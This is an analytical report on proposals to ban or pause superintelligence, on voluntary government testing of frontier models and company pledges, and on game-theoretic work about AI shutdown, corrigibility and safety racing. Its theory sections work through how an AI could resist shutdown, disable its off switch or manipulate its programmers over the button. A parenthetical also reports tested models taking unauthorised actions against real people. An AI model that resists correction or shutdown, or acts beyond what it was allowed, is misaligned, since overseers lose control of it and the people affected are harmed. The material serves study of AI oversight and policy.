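To enforce these limits, the members would track down the world's AI chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its top speed in a low-precision number format does roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 do 1.6 × 10^16. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a legal number of chips could therefore carry out a training run that needed approval without getting it, but would struggle to complete a prohibited one before somebody noticed.

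The treaty would also restrict research, which its drafters admit is "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary because better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for 10 years, work that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^19. One H100 chip could do that in under five hours, and inspectors cannot watch every chip in the world. Ten years is a long time to extrapolate a trend, but the problem would appear well before then. A treaty that limited only computation would have to keep lowering its limits until they covered ordinary people's computers.

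Miotti's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also centred on limiting computation. Scher and colleagues add the ban on research and expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. Conditions for ending the halt might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

### Defining something nobody has built

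Nobody can measure superintelligence before it exists. A law can base a ban on tests of what a system can do, a description of the harm people fear from it, or a measurable proxy such as computing power.

Tests of ability come closest to what most people mean by "superintelligence", but they require choices that the proposals leave open. "Human performance" might mean that of an average adult, a professional or the best specialist alive. Suppose a regulator lists 100 domains, and a model beats the average adult in 80 of them and the best specialist in 30. The American ban would cover the model if the standard were the average adult, but not if it were the best specialist. The average-adult standard would also cover useful systems that pose no particular danger. Any of these standards could miss a system that is superb at hacking and biology but mediocre at everything else. The regulator would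 also get the result only after training, when the developer of a prohibited model would already have committed the crime.

The American bill's second test would cover that lopsided system if it could disempower humanity, and the British definition works in a similar way. Both definitions address the danger that motivates a ban. But officials cannot safely test directly whether a system can overthrow a government. They would have to infer it from smaller tests of hacking, persuasion or planning, and a defendant's experts would dispute the inference. The British wording may also cover weapons, such as a swarm of drones with adaptive software that might be able to neutralise army units without being generally intelligent. The draft binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence would be subject to it.

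The British campaigners have not settled on one definition. The shutdown amendment in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". Because it requires all three, the amendment would not cover a system that could escape oversight and attack Britain without disturbing other countries, although the bill would.

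### What a compute threshold would reach

A compute threshold avoids these arguments, and inspectors can check a developer's figures against its chips and electricity bills. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (June 2025) that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The American pause would start at half that amount. It would therefore apply to a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and nobody considers superintelligent. Ten thousand H100 chips could reach the threshold in about 12 days. As The Standard reports it, the threshold also doesn't distinguish between kinds of AI, so it could cover a very large model that only generates video.

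It would also miss capable models. The table combines Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 with Scher and colleagues' estimates for two later models whose weights anyone can download. The last row applies their threefold yearly gain to GPT-4 over three and a half years, which gives 2 × 10^25 / 3^3.5, or about 4 × 10^23.

| Model | Training operations | American pause (10^25 or more) | Draft treaty (above 10^24) |
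|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | Covered | Prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Prohibited |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10^24 | Not covered | Prohibited |
| A new model as capable as GPT-4, September 2026 | About 4 × 10^23 | Not covered | Needs approval and monitoring |

DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b are much better at mathematics than the original GPT-4, although each was trained with at most a quarter of the computation. Their developers could have trained and published both under the American pause. A shutdown order could not recall either model once it was published, so the pause would not cover the kind of model for which a ban would be most useful.

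Adjusting the threshold every year would help. To keep up with the average trend, the secretary would have to lower it from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. But progress is uneven, and an annual review could come months after a large jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training does not restrict.

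For these reasons, a compute threshold makes more sense for the pause than for the ban. Stopping some harmless projects for a year or two is acceptable while officials look more closely. A permanent ban at the same threshold would outlaw models that people already use safely, and would still eventually fail to prevent a superintelligence.

### Why act before there is proof?

Supporters of a ban think it would be a mistake to wait for proof of danger, because the proof might be a disaster. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a training run will produce a dangerous ability. If legislators wait until one does, they will have to control the use of that system as well as the training of new ones, and controlling use means watching many more people. During a delay, chips would also spread more widely and governments would have time to build secret data centres.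 If AI systems learn to do most AI research, progress could become too fast for any legislature to keep up.

The 2026 incidents give this argument some support. After the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins, Sobel called superintelligence a national security threat and wrote in PoliticsHome that "this is an early warning shot". The incidents show that developers can lose track of what their systems are doing, but not that superintelligence is close or that a permanent ban is a better response than stricter control of tests.

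The American sponsors also argue that the companies agreed in principle to stop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta's commitment to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if they could not operate their technology safely. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023. But those promises depended on whether a company's safeguards were good enough, so they are better support for the pause, which would end once there were rules, than for a ban with no conditions for lifting it.

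The case for early action is convincing if the danger is as large as MIRI believes. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far above the risk governments accept from nuclear power stations. However, uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive makes waiting risky and also makes it hard to know how early is too early. If it is two years away, a ban now would come just in time. If it is 50 years away, governments would spend decades policing research for a danger they could have dealt with later and with better knowledge.

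### Vagueness and lost benefits

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared Bloomington's ordinance to a law against drugs that are "too strong". "How will we know?" he asked Indiana Public Media. The objection is more serious for the federal bill, since American courts strike down criminal laws that do not give people fair notice of what they forbid. The bill's recklessness requirement gives developers some protection, because a prosecutor would normally have to show that they knew of a substantial risk and went ahead. That is less reassuring when nobody agrees on what outcome they must have risked.

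Cate's comparison also suggests modelling a superintelligence law on real drug laws, which mostly list particular substances rather than ban any that are too strong. Officials add new substances as chemists invent them. Similarly, a regulator could publish a list of prohibited training methods and test results, with prison terms only for breaking a listed rule. The list would always be somewhat out of date, but developers would at least know what was prohibited. The general definition could guide the regulator without creating a crime in itself.

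A ban would also prevent some discoveries. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, and they list costs to industry and financial markets and the loss of America's lead. They reply that people would keep today's models and that the treaty would expressly allow specialised systems, such as those that drive cars. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues similarly that a ban in Britain would redirect companies rather than end AI-driven growth. These replies only partly meet the objection, because specialised models can do a good deal for medicine, but some of the hoped-for discoveries depend on a system that can connect many fields, which is the kind a ban would stop.

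Another worry is that governments would abuse the treaty's powers over chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could give perhaps one to ten people unmatched power. That could happen, but only if somebody makes a superintelligence obey, which the same paper considers unlikely on the present course.

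The benefits lost to a ban depend heavily on whether it can end. If superintelligence could one day be safe, a permanent ban would give up all of its benefits rather than only those from the years of delay. A later Congress could repeal Sanders and Casar's ban, but it would need enough votes and would have no agreed test for when to do so. The 2025 statement and the MIRI treaty are better designed in this respect because they at least describe the evidence that should change people's minds.

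## Voluntary pre-release testing and how far companies have kept to it

No national government has banned superintelligence, but American and British officials have been testing unreleased models since 2024. They do so by agreement with the companies, which decide what to do about the results.

### How a voluntary test runs

The company and the testing body first agree on who may see the model, how the testers will protect trade secrets and what they may publish. Then, days or weeks before a planned release, the company gives the testers access. They normally send the model requests over a secure connection while its weights stay on the company's servers. They also want a version without the usual safeguards, because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents, for example, if it refuses to discuss them. CAISI reported in May 2026 that developers frequently supply such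 versions.

The testers give the model sets of questions and practical tasks, such as breaking into a dummy network, and specialists try to get round its safeguards. In 2024, CAISI and UK AISI, under their earlier names, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They assessed its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. Testers send their findings to the company, which may fix the model, add safeguards, postpone the release or release it unchanged.

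How much testers find depends partly on how long they have. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run in 1,000, each run takes eight hours, and the testers can do 20 runs at once, or 60 a day. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 57 per cent after 14 days, 83 per cent after 30, 93 per cent after 45 and over 99 per cent after 90. Companies, officials or legislators proposed each of those periods in 2026. Testers with ten times as many computers could do 90 days' worth of runs in nine days, so a bigger budget can partly make up for a short deadline, though it helps less with work that needs human specialists.

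### The agreements with CAISI and UK AISI

The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, gave the government access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* in Tom's Hardware. The article counts these five companies, which do not include Meta, as all the major American laboratories.

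The agreements let evaluators from across the government take part in testing and work in classified settings, where they can use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

CAISI is in a weak position. It has no permanent basis in law, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes a tiny office with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. One director lasted a few days in April and the next a few months. Its new name includes "Super Intelligence", and two former officials say it has an informal duty to report to the White House. It has stopped publishing its findings. Publication matters a lot when testing is voluntary, because it gives companies a reason to fix problems before the public reads about them.

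UK AISI has more money, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model either. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and neither document is legally binding. Companies have nevertheless given the institute deep access. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber safeguards switched off, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. (The models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during those tests.)

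### Executive Order 14409

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the US government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls his June 2026 order "a full circle".

Officials and companies disagreed about how long the new review should last. A draft from May proposed 90 days and some companies wanted about 14, according to CNN reporting relayed in New Kerala's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but CNN's sources said it was voluntary in the draft too. The final order cut the period to 30 days, which Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive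 order* (2026) presents as a concession to business.

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking abilities. Developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

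The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. Many news reports count them back from the public release instead. If a company plans to release a model to its partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, officials could have access from 2 August. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that gave officials the model on 31 August would also be following the order.

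The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order to impose a licensing requirement, but Congress can still pass a law that does. Officials can also still use their powers under other laws, as they did the same month when they put export controls on two Anthropic models.

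Lawyers noticed the ambiguity early. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but says it builds "significant institutional architecture". Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, asks whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates". Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that, after the export controls, OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model. The threat of another ban may have encouraged them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since both companies had signed agreements with CAISI before June.

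### The unpublished testing framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House said they finished on time, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Officials discussed the framework with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

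Outsiders therefore know about the framework only from leaks. Nolan reports that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and a group of officials from several agencies will review it.

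Waiting for a nearly finished model lets testers see what customers will get, but any danger during training or earlier internal use has already gone unexamined. One reported provision would partly address this by keeping a submitted model in a high-security environment and limiting employees' access to it. If the report is accurate, the framework restricts internal use during the review, which few other proposals do. It would not affect what employees did with the model in the months before.

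The framework reportedly excludes models with published weights. That is a strange choice on safety grounds, since nobody can recall those models after release. The exclusion spares smaller developers some work, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

In September, 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, signed a letter asking Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted the standards, structure and operational details made public. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could help those companies shape the rules, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law. The request is reasonable, because officials could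 publish the deadline, the definition of a covered model and the procedure for choosing trusted partners without revealing classified hacking tests, which would help people train models to pass them.

### The White House accord of 29 September

The accord that Trump signed in September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia concerns the companies' own safety systems rather than government tests. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

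Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Staff monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems. The accord's text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

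Because the accord applies during training, it could catch problems that a test just before release would miss. Its main weakness is that it lets companies choose both the auditor and the standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty and make the same public claim.

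On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that by 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced how it will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. The auditors may start work a month before the standards they will audit against are settled. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It is too early to say whether they will keep to the accord.

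### The mandatory alternative

Senator Warner's bill would require developers to give a federal AI Safety Board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. The most important difference from the executive order is that the bill sets a minimum. The order invites companies to give access up to 30 days before release, so they can offer one day or none.

Some reviews could start later under the bill than under the order. In the example above, partners get the model on 1 September and the public gets it on 1 October. The bill's deadline, 45 days before public release, would be 17 August. A company using the order's full 30 days before partners get the model would have let officials in on 2 August. If "release" in the bill included sharing a model with partners, the deadline would be 18 July. Congress would need to define "release" carefully, because a developer could otherwise give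 a model to hundreds of business customers, call them partners and start the 45 days later.

Access would inform the board but not let it block a release. A company could wait the 45 days, read an alarming report and release the model anyway, unless another law let officials intervene. In that respect Warner's bill is much milder than Sanders and Casar's, which would require federal approval before deployment.

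| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | When | Can the company refuse? | Can the outsiders block release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Abilities and safeguards of a model | Before and after release | Yes | No |
| UK AISI agreements | Abilities and safeguards of a model | Before and after release | Yes | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking abilities of a model | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Yes | No |
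| White House accord | The company's safety controls | During training and deployment | Yes | No |
| Warner's bill | A new model | At least 45 days before release | No | Not through the access requirement |

### How well companies have kept their promises

The most detailed check on the earlier American pledges, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden White House drew up in 2023. These included internal and external testing before release, protection of model weights against theft, and public reports on what models can and cannot do. The researchers broke each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them.

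OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

A score based on public evidence will be too low for a company that does the work without describing it. This is especially likely with security, because a detailed account of a company's defences would also help thieves. The score can also be too high, since a company may publish a good policy that its staff ignore. The study is therefore better evidence that the public cannot verify many of the promises than that companies have broken half of them. This lack of verification is still a serious failing in a voluntary system, because public pressure is the main thing that makes companies keep their promises.

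The commitments made in Seoul in 2024 went further, because they included a promise to hold back any model whose risk was intolerable. Before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, companies also had to publish a safety framework explaining how they would stay below their risk thresholds. Some signatories missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft by then.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so most of the companies could have improved a great deal by copying one another. The scores do not measure compliance, however. The Seoul text left the content of the frameworks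 largely to each signatory, so a company could keep the literal promise by publishing a weak framework on time.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, grades companies on a wider range of safety practices. In its December 2025 index, the best of eight companies got a C+. Its panel of outside experts assigned the grades, but the institute chose the criteria, and a company that rejects the institute's view of the danger would probably reject some of them.

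The scores do not show individual disputes. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not given the British institute access to models before release. A year later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety report, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report the following month. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days.

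Most of these cases involve late or missing documents rather than a refusal to give testers access. Companies could argue that they had broken no promise, because the pledges rarely specified how soon a report must appear or which models needed one. A rule that set a deadline and defined which models it covered would have settled each argument quickly. Access improved later, as the CAISI agreements show, but outsiders have become less able to judge how testers use it. AP reports that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing.

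### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The strongest voluntary promise was Anthropic's promise to itself, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

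A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the one that stopped will have less money for safety research and less influence over the rules. But a safety promise matters most when keeping it would hurt the company, and a pause hurts a company most in a close race. A company can also persuade itself that its lead is not significant enough to require a pause. If every company adopted the same condition, only the leader could have to pause, and in a close race no company would have to.

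The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, in which Anthropic and the other signatories made no exception for a company without a lead. Anthropic could avoid an outright contradiction by setting its risk thresholds higher, since the commitment lets each company choose its own. The company announced the change and faced no legal penalty for it. Any government that had relied on the old pledge would have had to find another safeguard.

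### Speed, expertise and secrets

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it already happens, and CAISI completed more than 40 evaluations while Congress passed no law requiring any. Officials can also change an agreement when the technology changes, whereas a statute that named particular tests might soon be out of date. CAISI says it drafted its agreements with this in mind. But a company or a new administration can also quietly weaken an agreement. Congress could keep much of the flexibility by requiring companies by law to provide access and letting an agency update the tests.

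Cooperation also gives testers help that would be hard to specify in law. The company's engineers know how to get the best performance out of a model, and an outsider who uses it badly may conclude that it is harmless. A company that trusts the testers may give them a version without safeguards, an account of how it trained the model and quick answers when something looks odd. Under a legal duty, its lawyers might hand over only what the statute lists. This is a good reason to word a mandate carefully and to protect trade secrets, but a weak reason to have no mandate. Banks still share a great deal with their supervisors under a legal duty, partly because they will need the supervisors' goodwill later.

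Some critics think the present system is already too close to compulsion. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" made in secret and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Representative Trahan wants stronger oversight than Thierer, but she also objects to the secrecy and argues that the work belongs in a civilian agency. A clear legal duty with published criteria and a right of appeal could be fairer to companies than an invitation they are afraid to decline.

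### Selective access and no power to block

A company that volunteers for a test can choose the model, the version and the date. It can submit its main product and leave out an experimental model that only its staff use, or hand over a version that later changes. AP makes a similar point about the private evaluation firms that Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted, since the companies can limit the firms' access or stop using them. Developers with the most to hide can decline to take part. Competition for reputation may draw in large companies that sell to banks and governments, but it does little to attract a developer that publishes its weights anonymously or sells mainly abroad.

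The lack of a power to block a release causes problems less often, but those problems could be more serious. A company will usually fix a serious fault that testers find, because releasing a model with a known danger exposes it to lawsuits and embarrassment. The difficult case is when the testers are worried, the company disagrees, and a rival is about to release something similar. Voluntary testing leaves the decision whether to release to the company, which loses money by waiting. Testing does ensure that the company knows about the problem, and a written warning could count heavily against it in court afterwards, though that would do more to help victims of a limited accident than to prevent a catastrophe.

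A veto also has drawbacks. Testers who can block a product will face lobbying from its maker and its rivals, and they may become cautious because the public will blame them for a disaster but not for delaying a useful model. AP compares AI unfavourably with cars, which the federal government crash-tests, but American carmakers do not need federal approval before selling a new model. They certify that it meets published safety standards, and the government can test it and order a recall. An equivalent rule for AI would combine binding standards and mandatory access with a power to withdraw a model after release. This would suit hosted models fairly well, but for a model with published weights the government would have to act before release.

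## What theory predicts about shutdown, racing and unilateral bans

Governments have only a few years' experience with these remedies, all of it with models that engineers can still turn off. Lawmakers therefore have to rely partly on theory to judge how the remedies would work on more capable systems or under fiercer competition.

### The off-switch game

Almost any goal is easier to achieve while a machine is running, so a machine can have a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which that reason disappears.

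In the game, a robot is considering an action and does not know how much it would help or harm a human. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait for her to allow the action or press the switch. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her.

Suppose a robot's action would be worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. A robot that maximizes expected value will therefore wait and leave the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any mix of values, provided that the human chooses rationally and the robot thinks the action could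 turn out either way.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e, or 8 − 12e. That is more than 4 only when e is below one third. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by ignoring her. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be a bad idea.

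The limit on human error falls as the robot becomes more certain of its goal. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, rather than 80 per cent, waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If it is certain, any chance of a mistaken press is a reason to disable the switch. The same calculation applies when the robot is certain but wrong, the case that most worries supporters of shutdown laws. An inspector who confirmed that a company's switch works would still not know how the model would respond to it.

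An official who shuts models down whenever the chance of disaster passes 1 per cent will mostly stop harmless ones. That can be the right policy, but a machine that gave less weight to disaster would treat most of those orders as mistakes, and therefore as reasons not to obey.

In the paper's simulations, a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, and a company in a close race has a commercial reason to build confident systems.

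The result depends heavily on its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends it to any pattern of belief and human error, and calls the particular patterns in the original paper unrealistic. A bigger difficulty is that the robot must already be trying to do what is best for the human, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes as an open problem in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that a robot with some other way to learn what the human wants might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

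Even a well-meaning robot may resist shutdown if it knows something its operator does not. For example, it may have read a repair log showing that a machine is safe, while the operator sees only a warning light and would press the switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies situations of this kind and, according to *The Oversight Game* (2025), shows that private information can lead aligned agents to resist shutdown. This is a concern for anyone planning to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors.

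### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask what kind of goal would leave a machine with no reason to resist shutdown. They call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with people who are trying to correct it. Such a system tolerates shutdown, does not deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and builds new systems only if those are corrigible too.

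They then studied a machine with a shutdown button. The obvious design rewards it for normal work until someone presses the button, and for shutting down afterwards. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points, shutting down is worth c, and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The machine could give up 1 point of work to talk them out of it, which would cut the chance to 10 per cent. Leaving them alone has an expected value of 5 + 0.5c, and talking them out of it has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, or 8.1 + 0.1c. If c is below 7.75, the machine does better by manipulating the programmers.

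Raising c creates the opposite problem. If the machine could give up the same point to raise the chance of a press to 90 per cent, it would gain by doing so whenever c was above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove both results for the general case. They consider the second potentially very dangerous, because a machine that cannot reach its own button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

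Setting c at exactly 10 removes both incentives, because the machine's expected reward is then the same either way. But a machine that is indifferent to its button has no incentive to keep the button working. Designers would also have to get the compensation right in every situation. *Utility indifference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes one formula for this that researchers now believe is flawed.

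Soares and colleagues argue that penalties for deception do not solve the problem either, because they give the machine a reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalty does not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They also argue that uncertainty is not enough. A machine whose goal was to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants worked better, and would study the question, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. This objection applies to the off-switch game unless the machine treats a press of the switch as evidence that its whole idea of what people want may be wrong.

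Later researchers have relaxed the problem in different ways. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues across a broad class of situations, and instead ranks several separate goals in strict order. *Corrigibility Transformation* shows how to modify any goal so that it meets four of the five requirements. An extension covers the fifth, that any new agents the machine builds must also be corrigible. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal, so that if it could escape its limits, it would use that ability to turn itself off, revealing the danger. Such a system might manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this.

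*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions the requirements themselves, arguing that the right response to a shutdown request can depend on the circumstances. A machine that notices it is about to cause a catastrophe, for example, should perhaps encourage people to shut it down. This approach is closer to what lawmakers need, since a model running a power grid would have to hand over control safely before it stopped.

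No general solution exists yet. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem, although it seriously considers the possibility that rewarding deference in training will produce lasting deference. All these proofs also concern idealised agents that maximise expected value, and only experiments can show how closely today's language models resemble them.

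A shutdown duty could still do a lot of good. Soares and colleagues say it is easy to make a simple program stop when someone presses a button. A system is harder to stop if it can disable the shutdown code, manipulate its programmers or build a copy without a button. A regulator should therefore require a shutdown mechanism that cuts off computation and is beyond the model's reach, as well as evidence of how the model behaves when someone tries to use it. H.R. 9917 requires the ability to stop a model, but treats a model's interference with shutdown mainly as an incident to report afterwards.

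### Why competing developers neglect safety

A company that knows how to build a more controllable system may still not take the time to do it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

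A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. Here e stands for enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, each chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity therefore make everyone less careful. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
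|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Nobody's skill | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Nobody's skill | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | Nobody's skill | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | Their own skill | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | Everyone's skill | 67% |

When nobody's skill is known, all the teams cut corners by the same amount, so none of them improves its chance of winning. With two teams at enmity 1, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster if it does, so its chance of success is 25 per cent. A rule that forced both to be fully safe would double that. This is the best theoretical argument for mandatory standards, because it depends only on the companies' own interests.

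The last two rows show a more surprising result. Knowing about teams' skill makes the race more dangerous, because a weak team sees that it must take risks to win and a leader sees when a rival is close. This matters for what testers should publish, since scores for an AI system's abilities show rivals how far behind they are, whereas a report on safety failures exposes corner-cutting. The race model covers only information about ability, so it is weak support for keeping all test results secret.

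Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out that several companies can profit from AI at once, that customers sometimes pay more for a safe product, and that a team that loses the race can still cause a disaster. The model fits a race to superintelligence better than it fits the market for chatbots.

### When voluntary testing holds up

In a simpler game about testing, two firms get 3 each if both test their models properly and 2 each if both cut corners. If only one cuts corners, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

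| | Firm B tests | Firm B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Firm A cuts corners** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each firm gains 1 by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of the 3 they would each get if neither did. Firms that play this game only once will break a promise to test unless something else enforces it.

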